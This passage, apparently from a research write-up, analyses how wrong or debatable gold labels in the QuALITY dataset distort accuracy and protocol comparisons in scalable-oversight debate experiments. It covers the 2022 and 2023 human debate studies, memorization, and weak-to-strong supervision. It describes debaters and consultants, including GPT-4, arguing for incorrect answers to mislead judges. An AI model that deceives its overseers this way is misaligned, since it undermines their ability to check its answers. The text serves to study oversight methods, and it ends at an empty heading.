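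Contestable answers can also pass the filter without anyone misreading anything. Suppose that 5% of questions are contestable, with 80% of careful readers favouring one answer and 20% another, and that validators make mistakes 8% of the time on the rest. If the filter keeps only questions on which all validators agree, 3.4% of the remaining questions would be contestable with three validators, and 2.6% with five. The filter would also discard about 22% of sound questions with three validators and 34% with five, because a single careless answer removes a question.

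Each additional validator helps only a little if they all read in similar ways. To find the mistakes they share, someone probably has to look for evidence against the official answer. Validators had no particular reason to do that once they had settled on an option.

The comparison with later readers has several weaknesses. They worked with different samples of questions and may not have applied the same filter. Some of their objections were to debatable answers, while the calculation covers only wrong ones. The 4% and 9% are also not true error rates, since Pang and colleagues measured both against labels that the validators had helped to set. Later readers can be mistaken too. But even if nine out of ten of their objections were mistaken, a rate of 3% would fall only to 0.3%, which is still three times the higher of the two predictions, so independent mistakes are a poor explanation for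 the doubtful answers that remain.

### What language models' scores could show

Language models' answers can also be compared with the gold labels. The highest published score for a model given the full texts appears to be 91.2%. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) reports this score for a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 2,086 questions in QuALITY's development set. GPT-4o's answers therefore differed from about 184 of the gold labels. Its score is within the range of uncertainty around the human panel's 93.5%, so the two results don't show which was more accurate.

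There appears to be no published full-text score for a leading model released in 2025 or 2026. Pang and colleagues last updated the official QuALITY leaderboard in September 2024. Its best system scored 83.1% on the test set and 77.3% on the hard part, but it worked from retrieved extracts instead of whole stories. Researchers still use QuALITY. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) makes it the default test for a method of compressing what a model stores about a text, but the paper is testing the compression method, and its models include small ones such as Qwen3-4B.

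If a new model scored 97% on questions it had never seen, that would be evidence that many of the human panel's 24 mismatches were the readers' mistakes, because a model that read well would have rejected most of the wrong labels. At most 3% of the gold labels could be errors that the model noticed and avoided. Some of the other 97% could still be wrong or debatable, because a model with no preference between two reasonable answers would match the gold label half the time, and a model could also misread a story in the same way as the people who set the label.

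A model can also pick up clues from the way people write questions. Pang and colleagues trained one to answer without any story, and it scored 43.3%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned something about which options tend to be correct. Such a model might choose the option that a writer would have marked as correct, even where the text supports another.

### How memorized questions could spoil the inference

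The gold labels for QuALITY's training and development sets are public, so a model may have seen them during training. A model that remembers a wrong label will choose it and get credit. Suppose that 4% of labels are wrong and a model otherwise reads perfectly. It will score 96% if it has seen none of the labels, but 98% if it has memorized half of them. A researcher who didn't account for memorization would conclude from the higher score that only 2% of labels were wrong. A perfect score would be a reason to suspect memorization.

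GPT-4o's 91.2% comes from the development set, so memorization could have helped, but it is unlikely to explain most of the score. When Laitenberger and colleagues gave GPT-4o only about 500 tokens of retrieved material (a token is a word or part of a word), its accuracy was between 72% and 74%, depending on the retrieval method, and it rose steadily as they provided more. If GPT-4o had simply recalled the answers, the extra text would not have improved its accuracy. However, GPT-4o was instructed to answer from the material provided, which may have made it rely less on memorized answers. Even a few memorized labels could also affect an estimate of whether 3% or 6% of labels are wrong.

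A model can also know the stories without having seen the questions. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write a large amount of new text about 265 QuALITY articles and stories, trained Llama on it, and then asked 4,609 questions without showing it the originals. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, this gain was about 80% as large as the gain from letting Llama search the originals without the extra training.

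Learning a story's plot in training is less of a problem than memorizing the answer key, because the model can still reject a wrong label. But if its training text contains a mistaken summary of the story, the model may repeat the mistake, and its agreement with the gold label would not be independent evidence that the label is correct.

Training models on the questions themselves can raise their accuracy but also teach them false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, first taught six models about the QuALITY texts and then rewarded them for correct answers to 3,609 questions. Accuracy on 1,000 other questions rose by an average of 8.93%. The reward depended only on the final answer, and the models also learned false statements they had made before reaching it. When Atmakuru and Goyal turned these statements into multiple-choice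 questions, the models became 5.66 percentage points more likely to choose them, compared with 0.47 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The effect was generally stronger for questions that the models rarely answered correctly.

Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest how a wrong gold label could do damage, although their study did not cover wrong labels. A model rewarded for saying that Brandt repaired his own ship might learn a false version of the night scene along with the answer. It could later give the official answer with a plausible explanation, which a researcher might take as evidence that the label is correct.

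QuALITY's test labels are hidden, which offers some protection against models having seen the answers, although a model may still have learned the stories. Researchers could also ask a model the same questions without the text and see how much its accuracy falls. Questions whose official answers are known to be wrong would provide a more specific test. A model that reads the story carefully should reject those answers, so one that keeps choosing them has either seen the labels or made the same mistakes as the people who set them.

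## How label noise changes measured accuracy and comparisons between protocols

A judge who always found the truth would still score below 100% on a dataset with wrong or debatable labels. Label noise also shrinks the measured difference in accuracy between a good protocol and a poor one, so researchers need more debates to detect it.

### A debate on a wrongly labelled question

Suppose researchers hold a debate about who repaired Brandt's ship. The gold label is wrongly "Brandt", and the best distractor is "Tessa". The debater recorded as honest has to defend "Brandt", and quotes the line where he finds the engine running. The other debater quotes the night scene. The judge finishes with 95% probability on "Tessa", and the researchers mark the judge wrong.

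The wrong label affects more than one score. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the gold label, minus a small penalty for each extra round. This judge gave the gold label, "Brandt", 5% and would score about −4.3 before the penalty, while a judge who learned nothing and stayed at 50% would score −1. Debaters' scores depended on the same probabilities, so the debater who quoted the night scene would rise on the leaderboard for dishonest debaters. Participants also saw the official answer after each debate, so this judge could learn to trust decisive quotations less.

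In consultancy, a consultant who argues for "Tessa" and convinces the judge would count as a successful deceiver.

Something similar happened in the real debate about the two doctors, where neither option was true. The gold label was "Unknown" and the other option was "Blood, Brain". The debater assigned to "Blood, Brain" admitted at the start that both were wrong and quoted the line that gives the real specialties. The opponent claimed that the doctors had no specialties and just divided the work. The confused judge gave "Unknown" a probability of 60%, which was scored as correct, and the debater who had quoted the true answer lost.

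### Measured accuracy and its ceiling

Let A be a judge's true accuracy, how often the judge chooses the better answer when there is one. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong label, and u the share on which neither option is better, because both are defensible or both are false. The remaining share, 1 − e − u, is sound.

On a sound question, the judge gets credit with probability A. On a wrongly labelled one, the judge gets credit only by missing the truth, which has probability 1 − A. When neither option is better, the judge will match the label about half the time. Adding these together gives

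measured accuracy = (1 − e − u)A + e(1 − A) + u/2

The accuracy ceiling is the score of a judge who always finds the truth. Setting A to 1 gives

accuracy ceiling = 1 − e − u/2

Suppose that 3% of labels are wrong and another 10% of questions have no single best answer. If a perfect reader matches the label on half of that 10%, the accuracy ceiling is 1 − 0.03 − 0.05, or 92%.

A judge with a true accuracy of 90% who answers 1,000 such questions will get credit for 783 of the 870 sound ones, 3 of the 30 wrongly labelled ones and 50 of the 100 with no better answer. Measured accuracy is therefore 83.6%. Of the 164 recorded mistakes, 77, almost half, come from the labels. This share is larger for protocols that work better. For a judge with a true accuracy of 70%, the labels would account for only 71 of 332 recorded mistakes.

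Treating every contestable answer as a tie is a simplification, since careful readers might favour the official answer by 70% to 30%. If they did so for every contestable answer in the example, the ceiling on measured accuracy would be 94%.

Ties are a problem for an evaluation even though their labels aren't wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) makes this point about questions with duplicate options and pairs of nearly equivalent replies. Such items may be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test questions because researchers treat each label as the truth when they rank models.

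With four options, the ceiling is the same if each debatable question has two equally good answers. If m of the options are equally good, a perfect reader matches the label on average one time in m, and the ceiling becomes 1 − e − u(1 − 1/m). In the example, it falls to 89.5% if all four options are equally good. Cutting a question from four options to two, the gold answer and the best distractor, can also turn a labelling error into a question with no correct option. This happens when the gold label is wrong and the true answer is not the best distractor.

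### Why differences between protocols shrink

Rearranging the formula shows what happens to a comparison:

measured accuracy − 50% = (1 − 2e − u) × (A − 50%)

Label noise moves every score towards 50%, the score for guessing. It multiplies each score's distance from 50%, and any difference between two protocols, by 1 − 2e − u, which is 0.84 in the example.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
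| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 58.4% |
| 70% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 75.2% |
| 90% | 83.6% |
| 100% | 92.0% |

If debate is truly 10 points better than consultancy, the measured difference will be 8.4 points on average. The share of wrong labels counts twice in the factor because, when debate leads a judge to the right answer and consultancy doesn't, a wrong label turns debate's one-point lead into a one-point lead for consultancy, while a tie only removes debate's lead.

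The shrinking factor also equals twice the ceiling minus one, so a researcher who knows the ceiling can calculate the factor without knowing how many of the doubtful labels are wrong and how many are ties. A judge's true shortfall is the gap between its score and the ceiling divided by this factor, so the gap alone understates the shortfall. When the ceiling is 92%, the factor is 0.84. A judge who scores 83.6% is then 8.4 points below the ceiling, but the true shortfall is 8.4 / 0.84, or 10 points.

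Estimating the ceiling requires deciding which labels are wrong, and checkers can disagree about that. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, confirmed 191 errors in the test labels, but all three of the audit's checking models agreed on only 38 of these. The formulas are not very sensitive to which labels are counted as wrong. If two thirds of the wrong labels in the example were really ties, the ceiling would rise only from 92% to 93% and the factor from 0.84 to 0.86.

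### How many more debates researchers need

The number of judgments needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of its size. Shrinking a difference to 0.84 of its original size therefore multiplies the number needed by 1/0.84², or about 1.42. The true increase is larger because scores closer to 50% also vary more from sample to sample.

Suppose two protocols have true accuracies of 80% and 70%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every judgment is independent, they need about 290 judgments per protocol with perfect labels but about 454 with the noise in the example, an increase of 56%. If they collect only 290 with noisy labels, their chance of detecting the difference falls to 61%. For true accuracies of 90% and 80%, the number needed rises from about 196 to 360, an increase of 83%. The increase is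 larger when protocols work well because nearly perfect judges would otherwise produce very consistent scores.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many test items with noisy labels are needed to match one perfectly labelled item when measuring a single program's accuracy. They found that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. Their calculation assumes that the rate of wrong labels is known and that the program's mistakes are independent of the labeller's.

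Collecting more debates reduces random error, but the expected difference stays at 8.4 points. Removing the doubtful questions restores the full 10 points. In the example, researchers who could identify all the doubtful questions would need to start with about 334 questions to have 290 left, and would hold 290 debates instead of 454. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to reread the stories compared with holding the extra debates.

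If both protocols use the same questions, researchers can correct the measured difference in accuracy by checking only the labels of questions on which the judges disagreed. A question on which both judges choose the same option adds nothing to the difference, whatever its label. If the protocols' true accuracies were 80% and 70% and the judges' mistakes were independent, the judges would disagree on about 38% of sound questions. Checking only the disagreements saves some rereading, but it doesn't correct the measured accuracy of either protocol.

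### Performance gap recovered

If judges would otherwise guess, an accuracy of 75% is impressive when reading the full story gets them only to 80%, but less so when it gets them to 95%. Performance gap recovered measures where an accuracy falls between two reference points, in this case guessing and reading the full story.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for experiments in which a weak language model supplies the training labels for a strong one. They measured the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy after training on either the weak model's labels or the correct ones. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

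For a hidden-passage experiment, the equivalent formula is

performance gap recovered = (P − U) / (F − U)

where U is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and options, P is the accuracy of a judge using the protocol, and F is the accuracy of a judge who reads the whole story. A result of 0 means that the protocol didn't help, and 1 means that it was as good as reading the story.

If all three scores come from equally noisy questions, the noise cancels out of the ratio of their differences. Each measured score equals the true score multiplied by 1 − 2e − u, plus the constant e + u/2. Subtracting one score from another removes the constant, and dividing one difference by the other removes the factor 1 − 2e − u. The table uses the same noise as before and a fully informed judge who is right 95% of the time.

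| | With perfect labels | With noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed judge | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Judge after a debate | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Fully informed judge | 95.0% | 87.8% |
| Gap recovered, using the informed judge's score | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Gap recovered, assuming a top score of 100% | 60.0% | 50.4% |

Assuming a top score of 100% understates how much of the gap between uninformed judges and the top score debate recovers, for two reasons. Even judges who read the whole story make some mistakes, and ignoring these lowers the share recovered from 66.7% to 60%. Label noise lowers it further, to 50.4%, because it affects the debate score but not the assumed top score. If uninformed judges score 50%, the same noise would make a protocol that always led judges to the truth appear to recover only 84% of the gap.

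Researchers can avoid this by measuring the top score on the same questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did this by giving a language-model judge the full story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also compares debate with answering questions with and without the text. For human judges, however, Khan and colleagues used the 89% that Pang and colleagues' new readers had scored on QuALITY-HARD. They expected that figure to be too low because they had kept only questions that passed a unanimity filter. A top score that is too low makes a protocol appear to recover more of the gap than it did. For example, if judges score 50% uninformed and 75.2% after debates, and the right top score is 92%, using 89% would raise the share of the gap recovered from 60% to about 65%.

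Label noise cancels out of the gap recovered only on average. It narrows the distance between the lowest and highest scores but leaves plenty of random error, so the ratio becomes less stable, especially when the distance is already small. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a supposedly weak model scored 89.4% on one test, and the stronger model trained on correct labels scored 89.1%. The paper doesn't report the gap recovered in such cases because the measure has no sensible meaning when the weak score is higher.

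### Noise that is more common on hard questions

The calculations so far assume that doubtful labels are spread evenly over easy and hard questions. This is unlikely, because a wrong label can itself put a question into QuALITY-HARD. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) labelled pauses in Tamil telephone calls by whether the speaker had finished, and the labels show a similar pattern. An estimated 99.3% were right where two sources of evidence about a pause agreed, compared with 93.5% where they conflicted. These estimates are rough because they come from one listener's answers on 197 clips.

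Suppose that half of the questions are easy and judges get 95% of them right under either protocol. On the hard half, they get 75% right after debates and 55% after consultancies, so debate's true advantage is 10 points overall. If all the noise in the earlier example falls on the hard half, 6% of the labels there are wrong and 20% of the questions have no better answer. The measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 13.6 on hard questions, and from 10 to 6.8 overall. If all the noise falls on the easy half, the overall difference stays at 10 points. The ceiling is 92% in both cases, so knowing the ceiling is not enough to correct a comparison unless the noise is evenly spread.

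Label noise can also change the performance gap recovered. Suppose uninformed judges guess, and fully informed judges get every easy question and 90% of the hard ones right. Debate then recovers 78% of the gap with perfect labels, but appears to recover 80% when all the noise is on the hard half, because the noise shrinks the measured gap on the hard questions, where debate falls furthest short. The change is small in this example, but it makes debate look better, even though the same noise makes debate's advantage over consultancy look smaller.

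### Guessing the intended answer

The formula for the ceiling assumes that judges can do no better than chance when neither answer is better. But Michael and colleagues pointed out that correctly guessing which answer the question writer chose could raise it. In the debate about the doctors, the debater assigned to "Blood, Brain" suggested that the writer might have chosen that answer because the Red Doctor works on blood chemistry. That guess was wrong, but such arguments could often be right.

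If judges matched the gold label on 70% of the tied questions instead of 50%, the ceiling in the example would be 94%. The measured difference between two protocols would still be 8.4 points if judges guessed equally well under both. If they matched 70% of the tied labels after debates but only 50% after consultancies, debate's measured advantage would rise by 2 points to 10.4, slightly more than its true advantage of 10. Label noise can therefore exaggerate a difference if one protocol makes it easier to guess what the writer was thinking.

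Judges can also raise their scores on wrongly labelled questions by guessing the question writer's mistake. A judge who believes that Tessa repaired the ship but suspects that the writer skimmed the night scene will do best by choosing "Brandt". That answer earns credit but gives little evidence of whether debate helped the judge find the truth.

### When noise can reverse a ranking

Evenly spread label noise shrinks the difference between protocols, but the better protocol still scores higher on average unless 2e + u is greater than 1. Without ties, that would require more than half of the labels to be wrong. Random error can still put the worse protocol ahead in a small experiment, and this happens more often when label noise has shrunk the expected difference.

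*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language models' safety in different countries, simulates this kind of noise by randomly changing labels 1,000 times at rates based on observed disagreements. The models' rankings remained stable, but *XL-SafetyBench* notes that the simulation does not rule out systematic bias.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a result for a somewhat broader case. Some categories may have more wrong labels than others, but items within a category must all be equally likely to have one, and the correct label must remain the most common. Under these conditions, a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on correct ones. The proof doesn't guarantee that two imperfect classifiers will rank in the same order on both sets of labels. It is also doubtful that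 story questions meet the conditions, since a question about a misleading scene may be more likely to have a wrong label than a clear question.

The worse protocol can score higher when its judges match more of the bad labels. For example, some judges may choose "Brandt" without good evidence because a pilot seems the obvious person to repair his own ship. If the question's writer and validators made the same assumption, these judges will score better on that question than more careful judges who reject "Brandt".

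Let d be the better protocol's advantage on sound questions. Let m be the worse protocol's advantage in matching wrong labels, and t its advantage in matching the labels of tied questions. Then

measured difference = (1 − e − u)d − em − ut

The ranking reverses if em + ut exceeds (1 − e − u)d. Suppose that judges under the worse protocol match 80% of the wrong labels and 70% of the tied ones, compared with 10% and 50% under the better protocol. With 3% wrong labels and 10% ties, the noise would cancel a true advantage of about 4.7 points and reverse any smaller one. At these rates, the largest advantage on sound questions that noise could cancel is about 15 points, which would require the worse protocol's judges to match all the wrong and tied labels and the better protocol's judges to match none.

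Label noise can reverse which of two image classifiers scores higher. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compares two classifiers on a set of pictures with 40% of the labels wrong, where some pictures were more likely than others to be mislabeled. One classifier scored slightly higher on the noisy labels (46.5% against 45.9%) but lower on the correct labels (65.8% against 69.9%). Even this much noise reversed a true gap of only about 4 points.

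Model rankings tend to change little at more ordinary levels of noise. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, correcting the errors they found barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, correcting the labels moved the top model to 29th place and the last model to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the annotators' systematic mistakes.

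Part of that reversal is expected because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match the corrected one. With only two options, the reversal is automatic, since a judge who matches 80% of the wrong labels must be right on the other 20%. The corrected labels may also have favoured some models, because Northcutt and colleagues used one of the 34, ResNet-50, to propose them before people checked them. But the results show that the models best at matching the original labels could be worst at answering mislabelled items correctly, which makes a reversal possible.

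*BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten language models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, then removed the questions that its software had flagged for writing errors, such as unclear wording. Some models moved by up to two places, more than when the paper removed questions at random. The flagged questions didn't necessarily have wrong labels, but they evidently helped some models more than others. *BenchMarker* suggests that such questions would matter more in comparisons between models of similar ability.

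## The 2022 human debates: can label noise explain a null result?

A year before Michael and colleagues' debates, two studies tested debate on QuALITY questions and found no significant benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges in both studies could look at the story for a limited time, so these were not hidden-passage experiments.

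If many official answers were wrong or debatable, the arguments could have led judges towards the truth without raising their scores.

### One argument for each answer

The single-turn study used questions from a draft of QuALITY, each cut down to the gold label and one incorrect option. An incorrect option qualified if at least three of the five speed validators had chosen it or more than half of the untimed validators had named it the best distractor. Parrish and colleagues discarded questions with no such option.

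Either rule can favour questions with doubtful labels, because validators may have chosen an option that was true or as good as the official answer. The study had no unanimity filter, but Parrish and colleagues removed questions that were ambiguous according to QuALITY's records. This reduced the average number of questions per story from 14.2 to 13.3.

Fourteen freelance writers, chosen from 112 applicants, read the stories and wrote the arguments. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The writers did not know which option was officially correct. For each judge who chose their answer, they earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because a false answer is harder to defend.

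One question asks what showed that Si, a retired space pilot, was humble. The official answer is that he didn't realise he would be considered a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar. The incorrect option is his "quaint behavior" at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending this option argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige. Readers who agree about everything Si does could still disagree about which scene better shows humility.

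The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could see the story for 90 seconds, then had up to 30 more to decide on an answer. They saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Workers moved between these conditions but never judged the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition. The released data covers 1,472 questions about 112 stories. The table shows the workers' accuracy, grouped by how the incorrect option had qualified.

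| Who had picked out the incorrect option | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and untimed validators | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Speed validators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed validators only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the top row. If the rest were split evenly between the other two rows, judges scored about 67% with only the story, 73% with quotations, and 71% with both quotations and arguments. The quotations raised accuracy by about 6 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by about 2.6.

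### Adding counter-arguments

The two-turn study reused the stories, questions and arguments from the first. Ten freelance writers each received the two existing arguments on a question and wrote a reply to one of them, and could add further quotations. They earned 20 cents for each judge who chose their answer if that answer was correct, and 75 cents if it was incorrect.

Parrish and colleagues also selected judges more carefully and gave them more time. They hired 32 people for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best once shown the story. In the main experiment, judges had five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and quotations but no arguments.

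Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the payments made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been overconfident. The table gives the share of answers, excluding abstentions, that matched the gold label.

| Judgment | Without arguments | With arguments | Difference |
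|---|---|---|---|
| First, 60% threshold | 81.4% | 78.1% | −3.3 points |
| Second, 60% threshold | 81.0% | 77.7% | −3.3 points |
| First, 75% threshold | 82.2% | 82.0% | −0.2 points |
| Second, 75% threshold | 83.0% | 82.9% | About 0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Leaving out abstentions could distort the comparison if judges abstained on different questions when they had arguments. But if each abstention counts as half a correct answer, as if the judge had flipped a coin, accuracy is still lower with arguments in all four rows, by 0.8 to 2.9 points.

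### What the studies found about debatable questions

Neither study reports how many official answers were wrong or how often judges disputed them. The closest evidence comes from the two-turn study, in which four of the researchers read four stories in full and rated the arguments about them. They noticed two kinds of question. In one, the official answer was clearly right and the other option was false. An example that Parrish and colleagues chose at random seems to be of this kind. It asks about an alien ship's main concern, and the incorrect option says the ship is delivering its passengers to bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions.

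The other kind asked for a general interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The two sides' arguments seemed more evenly matched on these questions, which several raters thought might be "truly debatable to a certain extent". Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions, which they describe as having two answers that could both be correct but one that is better or more complete, made debate especially difficult in this setting. Some would therefore be contestable, while others would still have a best answer that a careful reader could identify. Parrish and colleagues don't report how common these questions were.

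The single-turn results hint at the same problem. Adding arguments lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when only the untimed validators had picked out the incorrect option, compared with 1.6 and 2.8 points in the other rows. One would expect this if careful readers had been tempted by options as good as the official answer, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Arguments also failed to help when only speed validators had picked out the incorrect option, which suggests that debatable distractors were not the whole problem.

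### How much noise would be needed

With 3% wrong labels and 10% ties, as in the earlier example, evenly spread label noise multiplies the true difference between two conditions by 0.84. Dividing by 0.84 to correct for this changes the single-turn study's difference from −2.6 points to −3.1 and the two-turn study's from −3.3 to −3.9, which makes the arguments look slightly more harmful. Differences near zero remain near zero.

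Random error might still have hidden a benefit. Parrish and colleagues give no confidence interval for the single-turn comparison, but we can estimate one roughly from the sample size. Counting the three judgments on each question as one, to allow for their similarity, gives a 95% interval from about −5.9 to 0.6 points. Dividing by 0.84 raises the upper limit to only 0.7. The true interval could be somewhat wider because the same workers judged many questions and each story had about thirteen questions.

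Suppose the arguments truly helped by 10 points, about the size of debate's advantage over consultancy in the 2023 experiment. Shrinking this to 0.6 points would require a factor of 0.06, for example from 3% wrong labels and 88% ties. The judges' scores rule out a factor that low, because even a perfect judge would then score only 53%. Judges with quotations scored about 73%, which requires a factor of at least 0.46. Even with a factor of 0.46, the upper limit for the arguments' benefit would be about 1.3 points.

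A hidden benefit is harder to rule out in the two-turn study because Parrish and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor confidence intervals. One of their tests seems to have used data from only 13 judges. If there were 500 independent judgments in each condition, the 95% interval for a measured difference of zero would extend to about 4.7 points, or 5.6 after correction for the example's label noise. A benefit of that size would be worth having, but most of the uncertainty would come from the small sample, since the upper limit would still be 4.7 points without any label noise.

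Uneven noise could distort the result more if the arguments led judges away from doubtful labels. Suppose judges who saw both arguments and quotations matched the wrong labels 50 percentage points less often than judges who saw only quotations, and the tied labels 20 points less often. With 3% wrong labels and 10% ties, the measured difference of −2.6 points would hide a true benefit of about 1 point on sound questions. If both kinds of noise were twice as common, it would hide a benefit of about 6 points.

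Label noise could therefore explain the single-turn result only if doubtful labels were very common and the arguments steered judges away from them. The study had no unanimity filter, which makes a high rate more plausible, but neither study shows that the arguments affected judges that strongly on those questions. Parrish and colleagues released the single-turn judgments, so someone could test this by rereading the stories behind the questions on which arguments changed the majority's answer.

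Large benefits can also be detected using QuALITY's labels. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer four-option questions from the dataset. Four participants averaged 48.6% on their own and 76.8% when they could also chat with a language model that had been given the story. Each condition used a different random sample of 100 questions. Because these questions were not chosen for having a tempting distractor, their labels may have been cleaner than those in the debate studies. Still, the gain of 28 points is far larger than any the debate studies found.

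### Judges who could look for themselves

Michael and colleagues suggested that judges in the 2022 studies may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid little attention to the debaters. They say both studies gave judges 90 seconds, but judges in the two-turn study had five minutes, which would have made it easier to look for the answer. Parrish and colleagues had also chosen those judges for how accurately they answered after seeing the story, so they may have needed the arguments least.

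Response times in the single-turn study support this explanation. The median judge took 54 seconds with the story and quotations, and 57 seconds when there were also arguments to read. Two arguments of the maximum length would take roughly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so many judges must have skipped or skimmed them, or spent less time on the story and quotations. In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them because they were misleading, and the rest gave unclear answers. Workers who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who had ignored them, while those who read the quotations did better than those who didn't.

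Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. In a pilot for the single-turn study, judges who saw arguments did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In the two-turn pilot, the selected judges had no time limit on the arguments and typically spent 73 seconds on the opening ones and 56 on the replies. Five minutes should therefore have been enough to read everything.

Access to the story cannot be the whole explanation either, because Bowman and colleagues' participants also had it and still benefited greatly from help. But they often used the model to find quotations, and the unassisted scores came from people who had to search alone. In the debate studies, judges without arguments already had quotations chosen by someone who had read the whole story, and could click on a quotation to see it in context. Improving on that baseline with arguments is harder than improving on an unaided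 search.

### Short debates with little rebuttal

After the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues suggested that independent arguments might mislead judges because neither side could point out the other's mistakes. The results of the two-turn study did not support this idea. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect ones clearly responded to the opposing argument, yet accuracy with arguments barely changed between the first judgment and the second. In the rounds with the 75% threshold, accuracy rose by about a percentage point with arguments and by almost as much without them.

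One reply may have been too few. Michael and colleagues argued that debaters have less reason to be honest if they know when the debate will end, because nobody can challenge their last claims. The two-turn study still had this problem. Its opening arguments came from the single-turn study, whose writers had no reason to expect an answer, and the counter-argument writers knew that no one would reply to them. The judges also could not ask questions, so if an argument confused them, they had to search the story or guess.

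Evidence from language models suggests that adding a single turn may not matter much. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. It also found that judges were more accurate after one-turn debates than after reading pairs of independent arguments from models trained as consultants, even though the format they saw was the same. Debate training evidently helped judges even when the models could not rebut each other.

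The 2022 numbers therefore favour the explanation that the arguments added little to what judges could get from the story and quotations. They don't show whether the arguments would have been more useful with a hidden story, longer debates or judges who could ask questions. Michael and colleagues changed all three at once, so their better result doesn't show which change mattered.

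## The 2023 human debates: readers who disputed the official answers

In the 2023 experiment at New York University, judges who never saw the story chose the official answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Afterwards, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether they thought the official answer was right. Neither 2022 study reported anything similar, so this is the first of these experiments whose label noise we can estimate from its own data.

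### How the experiment worked

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY-HARD, using only those about science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. They kept only questions on which the validators were unanimous, and left out those that, according to the validators, needed no more than a sentence or two of context, because a debater could have settled them with one quotation. About 59% of the questions came from the training set, where the unanimity filter is weaker because only three validators had to agree. The rest came from the development set, where five had to agree.

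The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Usually two or three participants read a story and argued about it while the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because judges would learn part of the plot from the first debate.

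The 10-point difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The percentages are consistent with 130 correct judgments out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21 points. The comparison was not fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began the debates in February but developed consultancy only in June, and some participants had changed by then. When they allowed for differences between judges, the result remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). They sometimes held several debates on one question, and the 154 debates seem to have covered only about 107 questions.

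GPT-4 also took the place of the human experts in some debates and consultancies, again with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, a difference too small to show that either method was better. GPT-4 was not good at defending incorrect answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the incorrect answer in a consultancy, compared with 74% when it defended the correct one. Human consultants who defended the incorrect answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

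### How debaters rated the official answers

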